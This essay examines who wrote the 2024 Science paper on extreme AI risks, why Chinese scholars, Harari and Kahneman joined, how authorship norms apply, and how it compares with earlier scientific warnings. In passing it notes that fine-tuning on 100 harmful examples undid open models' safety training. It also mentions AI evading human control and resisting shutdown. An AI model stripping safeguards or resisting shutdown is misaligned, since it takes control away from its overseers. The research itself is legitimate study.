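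The mention of China's rules is weaker evidence. It appears in a group of references that also covers the Bletchley Declaration, the G7, the United States, the European Union and Britain. The Chinese and British documents have the same access date, 12 February 2024, which suggests that one person was going down a list of jurisdictions. Someone revising the paper for *Science* would have needed such a passage anyway, because governments had done a lot since October. However, China's rules dated from July 2023, so the authors could have cited them in the preprint but did not.

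Citing the Chinese rules as a first step was also rather generous. They require companies to carry out safety evaluations, but Singer and colleagues explain that these focus mainly on preventing politically sensitive content. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which makes it easy to mistake censorship rules for rules about dangerous AI. Xue and Gao, who were among the authors, understood the distinction very well. But a short article leaves little room to explain it, and a list of governments that had started to act would have looked odd without China.

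The authors did not cite Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative alongside these rules. In it, the government stressed national sovereignty, equal rights for developing countries and a leading role for the United Nations. Chinese officials would most likely have wanted these points included if they had been steering the text. The authors also warned that AI in the hands of a few powerful actors could enable pervasive surveillance, a theme Beijing would not have picked. This doesn't show what the four said about the drafts, but it makes it unlikely that they joined to insert their government's positions.

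### An unusual kind of collaboration

American and Chinese scientists had plenty of opportunities to work together. Wasil and Durgin cite an estimate that 26% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022 came from China and 28% from the United States. Researchers in the two countries also collaborated on safety. In the autumn of 2023, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and the University of California, Santa Barbara showed that 100 harmful examples and an hour on one graphics processor could undo the safety training of several open-source models. Of the seven technical papers in Concordia AI's roundup of Chinese safety research, this is the only one for which the newsletter names an American university, though seven papers are far too few to estimate how common such collaboration was.

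Joint writing about policy was rarer. Wasil and Durgin took their examples of joint US–China statements on extreme AI risk and its governance from only three sources: the Bletchley Declaration, a United Nations resolution and the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Governments adopted the first two, so the dialogues were their only example from scholars. Their list is incomplete, since it omits the *Science* paper, which they cite elsewhere, and they did not set out to search systematically. But if joint policy texts by American and Chinese scholars had been common in early 2024, they would surely have found more.

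The difference arises because researchers who train a model together need to agree on the method and the results, while Policy Forum coauthors also have to agree on what both of their governments should do. People in their own countries may hold those recommendations against them.

### Conviction, standing and influence

The simplest explanation for Yao is that he believed the paper's argument. He had talked about AI safety for about three years before the preprint, he already had his field's highest award, and he was still warning about loss of control in 2025. Xue's record is almost as long. In April 2026 he spoke about existential risk at a meeting on Capitol Hill alongside his coauthor David Krueger, according to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). People who join a cause for publicity usually drop it sooner, though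 later behaviour cannot prove what someone believed in 2023.

International reputation may have mattered more to the others. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* acknowledges that some of these experts speak about AI safety largely to be counted among the world's farsighted technologists. The essay considers this more likely when someone's engagement is recent and limited. By that test, Gao is the most likely of the four to have joined for the prestige, and an article in *Science* with Geoffrey Hinton would be prestigious for almost any scholar of politics. However, the test is unfair to someone whose earlier work may not have reached English readers.

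The essay's author also rejects the idea that Chinese warnings are a performance for foreigners, since most of the statements cited were in Chinese and for audiences in China. That argument does not fully apply to this paper, which is in English and addresses governments around the world. It applies better to Yao and Xue, who had both made the same case in China.

National interest is a weak explanation for why the Chinese authors joined. American companies led the field in 2023, so rules aimed at the most powerful systems would have affected American laboratories first. But Chinese companies were trying hard to catch up, and the same rules would have applied to them when they did. The American authors, who had no such motive, asked for the same rules.

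The most interesting possibility is that they joined to gain influence at home, which would explain why a Chinese policy adviser would write for an English-language journal. Singer and colleagues conclude that including leading Chinese figures in international forums and publications helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though it still ranked below economic growth. An official may pay more attention to a concern that a professor has published with the world's most famous AI scientists than to one the professor raises privately. Xue's institute put *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* on its website in May 2024, and Tsinghua publicised a full translation, so the paper reached Chinese readers under a name they knew.

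News of foreign events can reach China in the same way. A researcher who studied more than 60 mainland media sources on recent Western essays about AI safety found that Chinese writers often summarised the essays credibly and with some urgency, but tended to avoid US–China competition and Communist Party control. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes this work and adds that a Chinese commentary on Xue's Capitol Hill panel appeared on several sites. This evidence dates from well after the paper, but Xue and Yao knew the Chinese policy world well enough to expect similar coverage.

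Joining seems to have carried only modest risks for men of their rank, and the main one was political. Sheehan notes that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat a party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. The authors wanted governments to be ready to pause the development of exceptionally capable systems, so a rival could have accused them of helping to hold China back. But six days before the preprint came out, Xi had endorsed the principle of keeping AI under human control, which gave them some political protection even if they had agreed to join earlier.

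Younger researchers had more to lose. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30% of his time on safety research, partly because he could not get enough funding, and that the work did not guarantee career rewards. Yao, a dean with a national reputation, did not have that problem. Shortly after *Science* published the paper, Xi sent him a letter congratulating him on twenty years of work in China.

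## Why were a historian and a psychologist listed as authors?

Yuval Noah Harari and Daniel Kahneman are the only two of the 25 authors who did not work on AI or its regulation. Both had talked about AI in public for years and were far better known to the general public than most of their coauthors. Apart from one line about Kahneman in the acknowledgements, nobody seems to have said what either of them did for the paper. They were already on the list when Bengio and colleagues released the preprint in October 2023, so they were not added at the last minute to get the article into *Science*.

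### What Harari could add

Harari trained as a historian of medieval and early modern warfare, and his popular histories of humankind have sold tens of millions of copies. In *Homo Deus* (published in English in 2016), he asked what would happen to people's economic and political value if algorithms outperformed them at most things. In March 2023 he signed the open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. A month later he argued in *The Economist* that AI had become dangerous in a new way by mastering language, because money, laws and religions depend on stories people tell one another. He also wanted an agency to check new AI tools before their release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

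He therefore agreed with much of the paper before it was written. This made him easy to invite, but his name, like Bengio's and Russell's, was weak evidence that concern was spreading.

A historian could have helped with the paper's comparisons. The authors say they draw on lessons from other safety-critical technologies, and they contrast AI with climate change, which the world took decades to acknowledge and confront. They want governments to have rules ready before the worst harms appear, so it matters how often governments have managed this with earlier technologies and how often they have waited for a disaster. Harari could comment on that, but it is not his specialty. A historian of technology or regulation would have been a better choice if the organisers had wanted historical expertise alone, so Harari's audience was probably a large part of the reason for including him.

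### What Kahneman could add

Kahneman won the 2002 Nobel Prize for bringing psychological research on decisions under uncertainty into economics, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Try to design an approach to making a judgment* (2022). The paper is about this kind of decision. Its authors do not know when very capable AI will arrive, but they ask governments to spend money and restrict companies because being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. Preparation is worthwhile if the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, is greater than the cost of preparing. The authors do not estimate any of these quantities, so readers have to rely on judgement, and Kahneman spent his career studying how judgement goes wrong.

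That research could have made him a useful critic of his coauthors. People often neglect dangers they have never experienced, but they also overestimate dangers that are easy to picture, and films have made a robot uprising easy to picture.

Kahneman's own remarks about AI go back at least to a conference of economists in September 2017. In the published version, *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman, 2019), he admits that he could not understand most of the previous day's talks. He saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do, since the brain is also a computer and "there is no magic there". He was surprised by the speed of progress, noting that AI had won at the board game Go far sooner than the ten years people had expected.

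He was blunter in a *Guardian* interview of May 2021, quoted in Mind Matters (2021). He said that AI was clearly going to win against human intelligence and that people would not adapt easily to exponential change. He declined to make forecasts but expected massive disruption. He was also an invited speaker at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, where he discussed human and machine intelligence (NeurIPS, *A Conversation on Human and Machine Intelligence*, 2021). AI researchers were evidently interested in his views well before Brauner and Mindermann started on their paper.

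These remarks fit the paper's claim that AI progress has no fundamental reason to stop at human level. None of them mentions AI escaping human control, though, and in 2017 Kahneman told the economists to replace humans with algorithms whenever possible, because people are "noisy", giving different answers to the same question on different occasions. He cited research in which a simple equation, built to predict a clinician's judgements, predicted the actual outcomes better than the clinician did. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", by contrast, raises the concern that companies and governments will hand decisions to AI and cut back on human checks.

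The two positions are compatible, because an equation that imitates a clinician has no goals of its own and cannot resist being switched off. But few people who knew Kahneman's earlier remarks would have expected him to call for limits on AI's autonomy. His support was better evidence than Harari's that the argument could persuade people who didn't already agree with it.

He may also have been easy to reach. According to NeurIPS's biography, he taught at the Hebrew University from 1970 to 1978 and at Berkeley from 1986 to 1994, and was still a fellow of the Hebrew University's Center for Rationality. Seven of his coauthors worked at one of these universities, and any of them could have made the introduction, but there is no record that one did.

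### Signs of their input

The authors' version of *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* has 95 references, none to work by Harari or Kahneman. Lack of space cannot be the reason. The paper cites no work of history and no psychological research on human judgement, but it does cite a 1989 article on an early computer worm and a handbook chapter on social choice theory by the economist Amartya Sen.

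A coauthor can improve a text without adding a citation, and a few passages are at least close to Harari's and Kahneman's interests. The authors warn that AI could "weaken our shared understanding of reality that is foundational to society", which is very close to Harari's argument in *The Economist*. They also warn that competition and overconfidence could lead developers to cut corners, and overconfidence is one of the best-known topics in Kahneman's field.

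The proposal for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones is a more interesting match for Kahneman's views. In 2017 he said that where an algorithm could not replace a person, the person should imitate an algorithm by following a disciplined procedure. In the 2022 interview he urged people to decide how to make a judgement before making it, instead of trusting their intuition. Automatic rules set the procedure in advance for regulators, who would otherwise have to decide under pressure, while companies lobbied them, whether AI had become dangerous enough to act on.

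None of this is strong evidence, because misinformation and overconfidence are common worries and many people working on AI policy in 2023 were discussing rules tied to capabilities. The text is consistent with both men having sent a page of helpful comments, but it would probably look much the same if they had sent none.

### Who counts as an author?

The best-known authorship rules come from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the editors recommend that every author meet all four of these criteria:

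1. The author made a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. The author drafted the work or reviewed it critically for important intellectual content.
3. The author gave final approval of the version to be published.
4. The author agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

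Anyone who meets only some of them belongs in the acknowledgements.

Kiermer, Adams and colleagues (2026) report in *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* that the publisher of *Science* links to these criteria in its authorship statement. The link alone does not show how strictly the journal's editors apply rules designed for medical research to an opinion article.

Monica Bradford, who worked for the *Science* family of journals, also helped to write a looser standard, *Transparency in authors' contributions and responsibilities to promote integrity in scientific publication* (McNutt, Bradford and colleagues, 2018). It proposed that drafting or substantively revising a text should by itself be enough of a contribution for authorship. Authors would have to approve the submitted version, and any later version that was substantially modified and involved their own contribution.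 They would be personally accountable for their own part, and would agree to make sure that someone looked into problems with the rest.

Because the article has no data, Harari would need to have helped conceive or design the argument, as well as worked on the draft, to qualify under the ICMJE criteria. Under the proposal by McNutt and colleagues, he could qualify by thoroughly rewriting the passage on social harms. He could not qualify under either standard just by agreeing with the paper and letting the organisers use his name.

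Kiermer and colleagues accept that in a team from several disciplines, not everyone has the expertise to review the whole manuscript, so they recommend that authors describe what each of them did. The 2024 paper has no such description. The omission is not suspicious, because journals that publish these descriptions tend to ask for them for original research. But two sentences about who wrote what would have answered most of the questions about Harari and Kahneman.

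### How common is honorary authorship?

Honorary authorship means listing someone as an author when their contribution doesn't meet the criteria for authorship. *Honorary Authorship* (Quaia and Crimi, 2021) describes one form, guest authorship, in which a paper's authors add respected or influential people in the hope of getting it published or giving it more impact. A sceptic would suspect the 2024 paper of guest authorship.

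The more familiar form is listing a boss as an author. *Automatically listing senior members of departments as co-authors is highly prevalent* pools ten surveys, in which 20% of health researchers reported that their departments automatically added a senior member to every article they submitted. Neither Harari nor Kahneman had that sort of power over Brauner and Mindermann.

*Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) provides the best estimates of how often honorary authorship happens. It combined surveys that asked each researcher about one particular paper, and the estimates depended heavily on which question was asked.

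| What the surveys asked | Papers with an honorary coauthor |
| --- | --- |
| Did any coauthor contribute too little? (no criteria given) | 26% |
| Did any coauthor contribute too little under the ICMJE criteria? | 18% |
| Did any coauthor do only certain minor tasks? | 51% |

The minor tasks included recruiting coauthors, reviewing the manuscript and approving it before submission. If Harari only read and approved a draft, he would count as an honorary author by this measure, as would at least one person on about half of the papers in the surveys. Researchers evidently consider many such people real coauthors unless they are asked exactly what each person did.

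These figures are rough. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues had low or critically low confidence in every result, and in 17 of the 19 surveys fewer than half of the people contacted replied. The surveys covered only the health sciences. But the percentages are per paper, and a list of 25 authors offers more chances for an honorary author than the much shorter lists common in medicine. It would not be surprising if the 2024 paper had one or two honorary authors.

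### Kahneman's approval

Kahneman died on 27 March 2024, nearly eight weeks before *Science* published the article. On LessWrong, one reader objected that he could not have consented to the final version, which might contain things he would not have endorsed. JanB replied that Kahneman had approved all the substantial content in the version after peer review. A member of the team added that they had looked into academic norms and concluded that listing him was probably the standard choice, especially since the other authors, as far as that person remembered, had not approved the final edits either.

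If this last point is right, Kahneman had approved as much of the text as most of the living authors had. But ICMJE expects every author to approve the published version, so those authors fell short of its standard too. McNutt and colleagues would not object, provided the late changes were small.

The changes seem to have been small, although work on the paper clearly continued after his death. The reference list in the authors' version gives 1 May 2024 as the access date for the online extinction statement. It also includes two papers from April, but Gillian Hadfield cowrote both, so the team could have planned earlier to cite them.

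In their own version of the abstract, the authors wrote that there was no consensus on how the risks arise or how to manage them, and called the text a "short consensus paper". The abstract published in *Science* mentions only the disagreement about managing the risks and omits the label. An editor probably cut both for length. Losing the label matters slightly, because it helped readers understand the list of names, but it seems very unlikely that Kahneman would have withdrawn over it.

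Another LessWrong reader thought the right choice depended on whether authorship means contribution or endorsement, and regretted that it can mean either. Kahneman's death did not change what he had contributed in 2023, but he had endorsed a particular text, and nobody could endorse later changes for him. In a chemistry paper the contribution usually matters more, because readers want to know who is responsible for the result. A Policy Forum article has no result of that kind, and most readers of this one surely cared more about whether Kahneman agreed with it than about which sentences he had improved. It was therefore reasonable to raise the objection, even though he had approved nearly everything.

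### Rules for authors who have died

The ICMJE had no explicit rule for dead authors when Helgesson discussed the problem in *Authorship and the deceased* (2019). In *Perish and publish* (2022), Jung, Boutros and colleagues point out that a strict reading of the ICMJE's four authorship criteria would exclude all dead authors, because they cannot investigate questions about their work. Someone who dies between acceptance and publication can still meet the other three criteria. Kahneman's case was close to this, since he died after peer review.

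Helgesson and three fellow ethicists prefer a more generous reading, arguing that a dead colleague can sometimes be an author. They think the case is stronger the more the colleague did before dying, but that wanting to honour them is not a good enough reason. The American Meteorological Society, in its *Author Disclosure and Obligations*, explicitly allows a dead person who met the requirements to be a coauthor, and asks only the living coauthors to see and agree to the final version.

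Kahneman's authorship is easier to justify than that of most posthumous authors. Jung and colleagues identified 1,439 biomedical authors who had papers published after their deaths, 5,477 papers in all. Of the papers with an available submission date, 53% were first submitted after the author had died. By the time Kahneman died, he had been a named author for five months and had approved a peer-reviewed version.

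Removing Kahneman's name after his death would also have caused problems. When authors want to remove someone after submission, ICMJE tells editors to seek signed agreement from everyone listed, including the person being removed, and Kahneman could no longer sign.

All of this assumes that Kahneman contributed enough to be an author, and the only public evidence for that is the acknowledgement. His coauthors remember him there with gratitude and praise his "remarkable contributions to this paper and to humanity's cumulative knowledge and wisdom", but tributes aren't meant to give a careful account of who did what. Publication in *Science* is weak evidence that he qualified, because ICMJE leaves that decision to the authors, not the editors. One LessWrong reader nonetheless trusted the journal to have handled the matter properly because it had a reputation to protect.

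The acknowledgement at least states that he had died. German guidance on research integrity, in Wissenschaftliche Integrität's *What to do in the case of an author passing away*, accepts a statement in the acknowledgements as one way to be open about a death. Jung and colleagues found that only 1,701 of 3,850 posthumous papers (44%) mentioned the death there. The share is probably lower for posthumous papers in general, because the researchers identified the dead authors by searching acknowledgements.

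Some journals ask for more. Jung and colleagues report that the BMJ's journals ask for a dagger beside the name and a footnote with the date of death, and that *Pediatric Anesthesia* also requires the corresponding author to attest that all the living authors agree the deceased author otherwise qualified for authorship. One LessWrong reader suggested a footnote for Kahneman too, to explain that he had died during the writing and might not endorse everything in the final version. That wording seems too doubtful for someone who had approved the text after peer review. A better footnote would have given the date of his death and identified the version he had approved.

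## How do comparable articles and warnings choose their authors?

*Science* has published several other opinion articles on severe risks since early 2024, some with author lists about as long as the one Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann put together. Two famous warnings from the last century provide older examples of how names were chosen. Comparing the 2024 list with these articles and warnings gives a fair idea of which of its features were normal and which need explaining.

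### Five lists in *Science*

In April 2024, six weeks before the 25-author paper, Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell published "Regulating advanced artificial agents" in *Science*'s Policy Forum. They wanted governments to stop developers from building AI agents that plan far ahead and are too capable to test safely. This went further than "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", which asked governments to be ready to halt development if worrying abilities appeared. Bengio, Hadfield and Russell worked on both articles. They could evidently publish a warning about AI in *Science* with only two other coauthors, so the organisers of the 25-author paper probably wanted more from its author list than expertise and a place in a good journal.

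In July 2025 another group argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* that governments should base AI policy on evidence and make companies disclose more of it. According to Stanford HAI's notice of the same name (2025), the group included 20 scholars. Six months later, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that groups of AI agents could pose as ordinary people online, infiltrate communities and fake public agreement.

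The longest author list belongs to *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, a December 2024 article by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues. It warned about bacteria that scientists might one day build from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the "handedness" of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might infect people, animals and plants with little to stop them.

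| Article | Authors | Countries | Based in the US | Based in China | Turing or Nobel winners | From outside the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced artificial agents, April 2024 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Extreme AI risk, May 2024 | 25 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mirror life, December 2024 | 38 | 9 | 26 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence-based AI policy, July 2025 | 20 | 4 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
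| AI swarms, January 2026 | 22 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The country totals include every address an author gave and count Taiwan separately, while the columns for the US and China use only each author's first address. The prizes are those the authors held when the article was published. The last column counts authors who had not worked on the article's subject, a closely related science or any related policy, and this count is partly a matter of judgement.

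The 2024 paper's author list looks ordinary in length beside these articles, but its four prize-winners are unusual, since the mirror-life article has only two among 38 authors. The order of the names also makes the prize-winners easier to notice. The 2024 paper lists its three Turing Award winners first, whereas Adamala and colleagues are in alphabetical order, as are Schroeder and colleagues apart from the first two names and the last. A short citation shows only the first author, so the 2024 paper appears at the top of Schroeder and colleagues' reference list as "Y. Bengio et al." Alphabetical order would have put Abbeel's name there instead.

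The 2024 paper is more distinctive for how its authors were spread across countries than for the number of countries. Only 28% of them worked in the United States, compared with 41% for the article on AI swarms, 68% for the one on mirror life and 90% for the one on evidence-based policy. This would have made it hard for a reader in Europe or Asia to dismiss the paper as an American project.

None of the other AI articles has an author in mainland China, though there are plausible reasons for that. The 2025 article discusses American policy at length, and its authors advise the Trump administration on using a 2019 law about evidence, though one of them, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, is a specialist on China. The article on AI swarms mentions deepfakes in Taiwan's 2024 election, and one of its authors, Audrey Tang, gave Taiwan's foreign ministry as an address, so a professor at a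 state university in Beijing would have found it very awkward to be a coauthor.

Tang and Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021, are the public figures on the AI swarms article's author list. Both became known partly for fighting the kind of manipulation the article is about, Tang as Taiwan's digital minister and Ressa as head of the Philippine news site Rappler. Yuval Noah Harari and Daniel Kahneman were famous for work on subjects other than their article's, which is true of nobody on the other four author lists.

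Eight of the 20 authors in 2025 (40%) disclosed posts at AI companies or advisory work for them, including a part-time job at Meta. The share for the 2024 paper was 28%.

Dawn Song is on all three of the longer AI lists, perhaps because organisers ask people who have said yes before, or because few AI researchers of her standing want to write about policy.

### How biologists assembled the mirror-life list

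"Confronting risks of mirror life" describes how it was written in much more detail than the 2024 paper does. According to the accepted manuscript, John Glass and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak chaired the working group that produced the article. Jaspreet Pannu wrote the first draft, she and five others revised it, and the remaining authors contributed to later drafts. Half of the 38 authors also wrote a technical report of about 300 pages. An opinion article can therefore include an account of who did what.

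Accounts differ on who raised the danger first. The New York Times (2024) reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist, took his concerns to Open Philanthropy, which funds work on pandemics and AI. Ornes, in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, writes that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group had suggested looking into the danger, and that the organization began paying for Esvelt's research in 2019. In either case, its staff then brought researchers working towards mirror cells together with specialists in immunology, plants and evolution.

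These specialists spent weeks searching the literature for reasons to doubt the danger was real. Most of the authors say they were sceptical at first. Kate Adamala, the first author, had been working on mirror cells, and she and her colleagues gave up that work.

A funder already worried about mirror life had picked the group, and its money had supported at least three of the six people who drafted the article. A critic could object to this, but the funder's role doesn't easily explain Adamala's decision, because she lost a research project she found exciting. Readers could also tell from her name, as they could not from a prize, that someone with a good reason to resist the argument had accepted it.

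The three authors based in China seem to have done less of the writing. None of them drafted the article or wrote the technical report. The article cites mirror enzymes made by Ting Zhu's team at Westlake University, but Zhu is not an author, and there is no public record of whether the group asked him to join.

Still, the role of the three Chinese coauthors was more than symbolic. Adamala and colleagues drew on biosecurity guidelines issued in 2021 by Tianjin University, where one of the three, Weiwen Zhang, works. The university announced the article under a headline that named the university before the "World Synthetic Biology Experts". Another of the three, Chenli Liu, later became a co-chair of a policy group on mirror life convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

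Both warnings needed authors from several countries because stopping the work in one country doesn't stop it elsewhere. If American funders refuse to pay for mirror bacteria, a laboratory in another country can still make them, and if one country halts AI development, others can continue.

*Science* has also published an article whose organisers listed authors and supporters separately. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) argues for restricting the small share of biological data that could help someone train a dangerous model. It has 12 authors, two of whom, Pannu and Thomas Inglesby, had also worked on the mirror-life article. More than 100 other researchers are named only as endorsers.

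It is a little unclear what these researchers endorsed. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that they backed the framework for governing data. The article's abstract says they endorsed an "entreaty" about the use of AI systems after a conference, which sounds more general. Even so, a separate list of endorsers would have suited the 2024 paper, because Harari and Kahneman could have supported it without raising the question of what they had written.

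### The Berg letter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what the resulting bacteria might do. The US National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, to lead a study group, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*. In April 1974 he convened seven scientists who had attended an earlier conference on the hazards, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Eleven people signed the letter that followed, so at least three signers had not attended that meeting.

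In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the dangers. The experiments included putting DNA from animal tumour viruses into bacteria and giving bacteria new resistance to drugs. They published the appeal in *Science*, and TIME's *Doomsday* reports that *Nature* carried it too.

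All eleven worked in the United States, and only James Watson already had a Nobel Prize. Berg, David Baltimore and Daniel Nathans won theirs later. The group had authority partly because it signed as a committee of the National Academy, which had asked for the study, but more because several members were doing the research in question. Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had helped to invent the technique, and a paper of theirs is first in Berg and colleagues' reference list.

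It was hard to accuse the signatories of holding back other people's work, since they were delaying their own. If they had been wrong about the danger, they would have lost time in a field where they were ahead. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the moratorium. Who signed does not fully explain this, because the field was also small, the pause was temporary, and few companies had any money at stake yet.

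### The Russell–Einstein Manifesto

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to warn the world about nuclear war in a way that neither side in the Cold War could dismiss as the other's propaganda. After he spoke about the danger on the radio, he received a letter of praise from Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a French physicist and well-known Communist. Russell told TIME that he particularly appreciated the letter because of Joliot-Curie's politics, and it gave him the idea of a joint statement by leading scientists from East and West.

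Russell then wrote to Albert Einstein, proposing a statement by perhaps "six men of the very highest scientific repute, headed by yourself". He later recalled that he had wanted respected scientists "of both capitalist and communist ideologies" (both quoted in McMaster University's *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto*). So from the start he was choosing signatories for their fame and politics. It mattered less whether they had studied nuclear weapons, which Russell himself had not done.

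Russell got the famous signatories he wanted. Nine of the eleven were Nobel laureates, including Russell himself, whose prize was for literature. Finding Communist signatories was harder, because scientists in the Soviet Union and China refused to sign, as History News Network notes. The only two were Joliot-Curie, who lived in Paris, and Leopold Infeld, a Polish physicist without a Nobel Prize. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* calls Infeld's endorsement crucial because he came from Communist Poland.

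Einstein wrote to Russell on 11 April 1955 that he was "gladly willing to sign your excellent statement", the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. He died a week later, almost three months before Russell presented the text to reporters in London. Like Kahneman, he was dead when the public first read the final text with his name on it. But Einstein's letter recorded his agreement, whereas the public has only the word of Kahneman's coauthors for what he approved. Joseph Rotblat, another signatory, emphasized the timing and called the manifesto Einstein's last message, according to Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955).

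Soviet scientists were more willing to join discussions than to sign the manifesto. It led to a conference in Pugwash, Canada, in 1957, and McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* counts three Soviet participants and one from China among the 22.

### Closer to Russell than to Berg

The 2024 paper slightly follows Berg's model, because Bengio and Hinton helped create the technology. But none of its 25 authors promised to stop doing anything. None spoke for a frontier laboratory, so they could not show restraint of their own as Berg and Adamala did. The nearest equivalent to Berg's letter would have been a joint promise by senior researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to postpone a particular kind of training.

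Russell's model fits much better. Like him, the organisers recruited some of the most famous scientists in the field, people from rival powers and a few names from outside the subject. Four of their authors worked in China itself, a kind of participation Russell could not secure. The 2024 paper also required them to agree on budget shares, licences and the conditions for a halt, whereas the manifesto made a general appeal to governments to renounce war and settle disputes peacefully.

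These five articles were picked for their similarity, so they cannot show what is normal for the Policy Forum as a whole. Among them, the 2024 paper's length, company ties and mix of technical and policy researchers are unremarkable. Having four authors in China is unusual for an article about AI, though the mirror-life group had three. The 2024 paper differs most clearly in having two famous authors from unrelated fields.

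People who want a wide range of names behind a warning usually collect signatures. When the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, it publicized the signatures of Nobel laureates, religious leaders and cultural figures, which indicated only that they endorsed the text. Brauner and Mindermann listed a similar range of people as authors of a journal article. This gave the names more weight than signatures would have had, but made it harder to tell what each person had done.

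## How did supporters and critics read the list as a claim to authority?

Journalists who covered the preprint in October 2023 put the authors' honours near the top of their stories. Mukherjee wrote for Reuters that the signers included "three Turing Award winners, a Nobel laureate, and more than a dozen AI academics". The headline led with the Nobel laureate. He was Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist, but Mukherjee did not mention his field, and many readers probably assumed he was an AI scientist.

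TNW's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) introduced Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton as "so-called AI godfathers". The nickname usually also covers Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is largely imaginary. Mukherjee called Bengio one of the three godfathers but didn't name LeCun.

Both articles called the preprint a letter. TIME corrected the same mistake, but its article still described Stuart Russell as a coauthor of "the letter" and said Pieter Abbeel had "signed" the paper. Russell called it a "statement" in his remarks to the magazine, so the authors don't seem to have minded much. TIME also introduced all 24 authors as "AI experts", although it later identified Yuval Noah Harari as a historian and philosopher.

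TIME's reporter was less impressed by the proposals, writing that they "do not break new ground" and matched what AI policy researchers who worry about extreme risks already wanted. The survey he compared them with is almost certainly *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, published in May 2023, which the authors cite in both versions. His judgement seems fair but narrow, because people who study AI policy and worry about extreme risks are a small part of the field.

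When *Science* published the article in May 2024, the University of Oxford's press release said that such a large and international group of experts had never before agreed on priorities for policymakers. This is true only if size and international range are considered together, since *Frontier AI regulation* had almost as many authors. The release also opened by calling all 25 authors "leading AI scientists", which is wrong for the six who worked mainly outside computer science. The journal's publisher was much more restrained. Its release, which Scimex reproduced in *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, credits the article to "Yoshua Bengio and colleagues".

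### What supporters took from the names

The day after publication, Akash (2024) recommended the article in *Mitigating extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users work on AI risk. He praised the article's "very respectable cast of authors" but said this should not affect anyone's view of whether its claims were true. He mentioned the cast because it would affect how some audiences, such as policymakers, read the article.

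Another sympathetic reader, awestover, put more weight on the names. In *science AI xrisk article*, awestover wrote that famous authors like Hinton gave "some authority" to the paper's numbers and its assessment of the field.

Hinton's name on the author list is a poor reason to trust the paper's numbers. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* states that AI chips become 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and that training algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient. Both figures come from studies that none of its authors wrote. The second comes from a study of computer vision, as a reader would learn by looking up the reference, but the paper applies it to AI training in general. For the estimate that 1–3% of AI publications concern safety, the most relevant author is Ashwin Acharya, one of the least famous people on the list, who cowrote one of the estimate's two sources.

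Akash's position suits readers who can follow the argument themselves. Ministers and journalists often can't, so they can reasonably treat expert agreement as evidence. How strong that evidence is depends on how the experts were chosen. If Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann mainly invited people they expected to agree, the 25 acceptances are almost no evidence of what share of researchers would have accepted. They do show that some very accomplished researchers take extreme AI risk seriously. That rebuts the idea that only cranks worry about it, but it is a much weaker claim than expert consensus.

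### LeCun's dissent

LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, was chief AI scientist at Meta when the preprint came out. DailyAI reports that five days later, on 29 October 2023, the physicist Max Tegmark posted that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the arguments of people like Hinton, Bengio and Russell. LeCun replied that very few of his academic colleagues believed in the doomsday scenarios. He called Tegmark, Bengio, Hinton and Russell "the singular-but-vocal exceptions", according to the text a forum user copied into *Regulate Us!*.

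LeCun's reply to Tegmark is the closest thing to a prominent attack on the list, though it did not mention the preprint. His description of academic opinion was already out of date, because Bengio, Hinton and Russell had just published a warning of possible human extinction with 21 other people, including Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Shai Shalev-Shwartz. LeCun could still have been right that they were a small minority.

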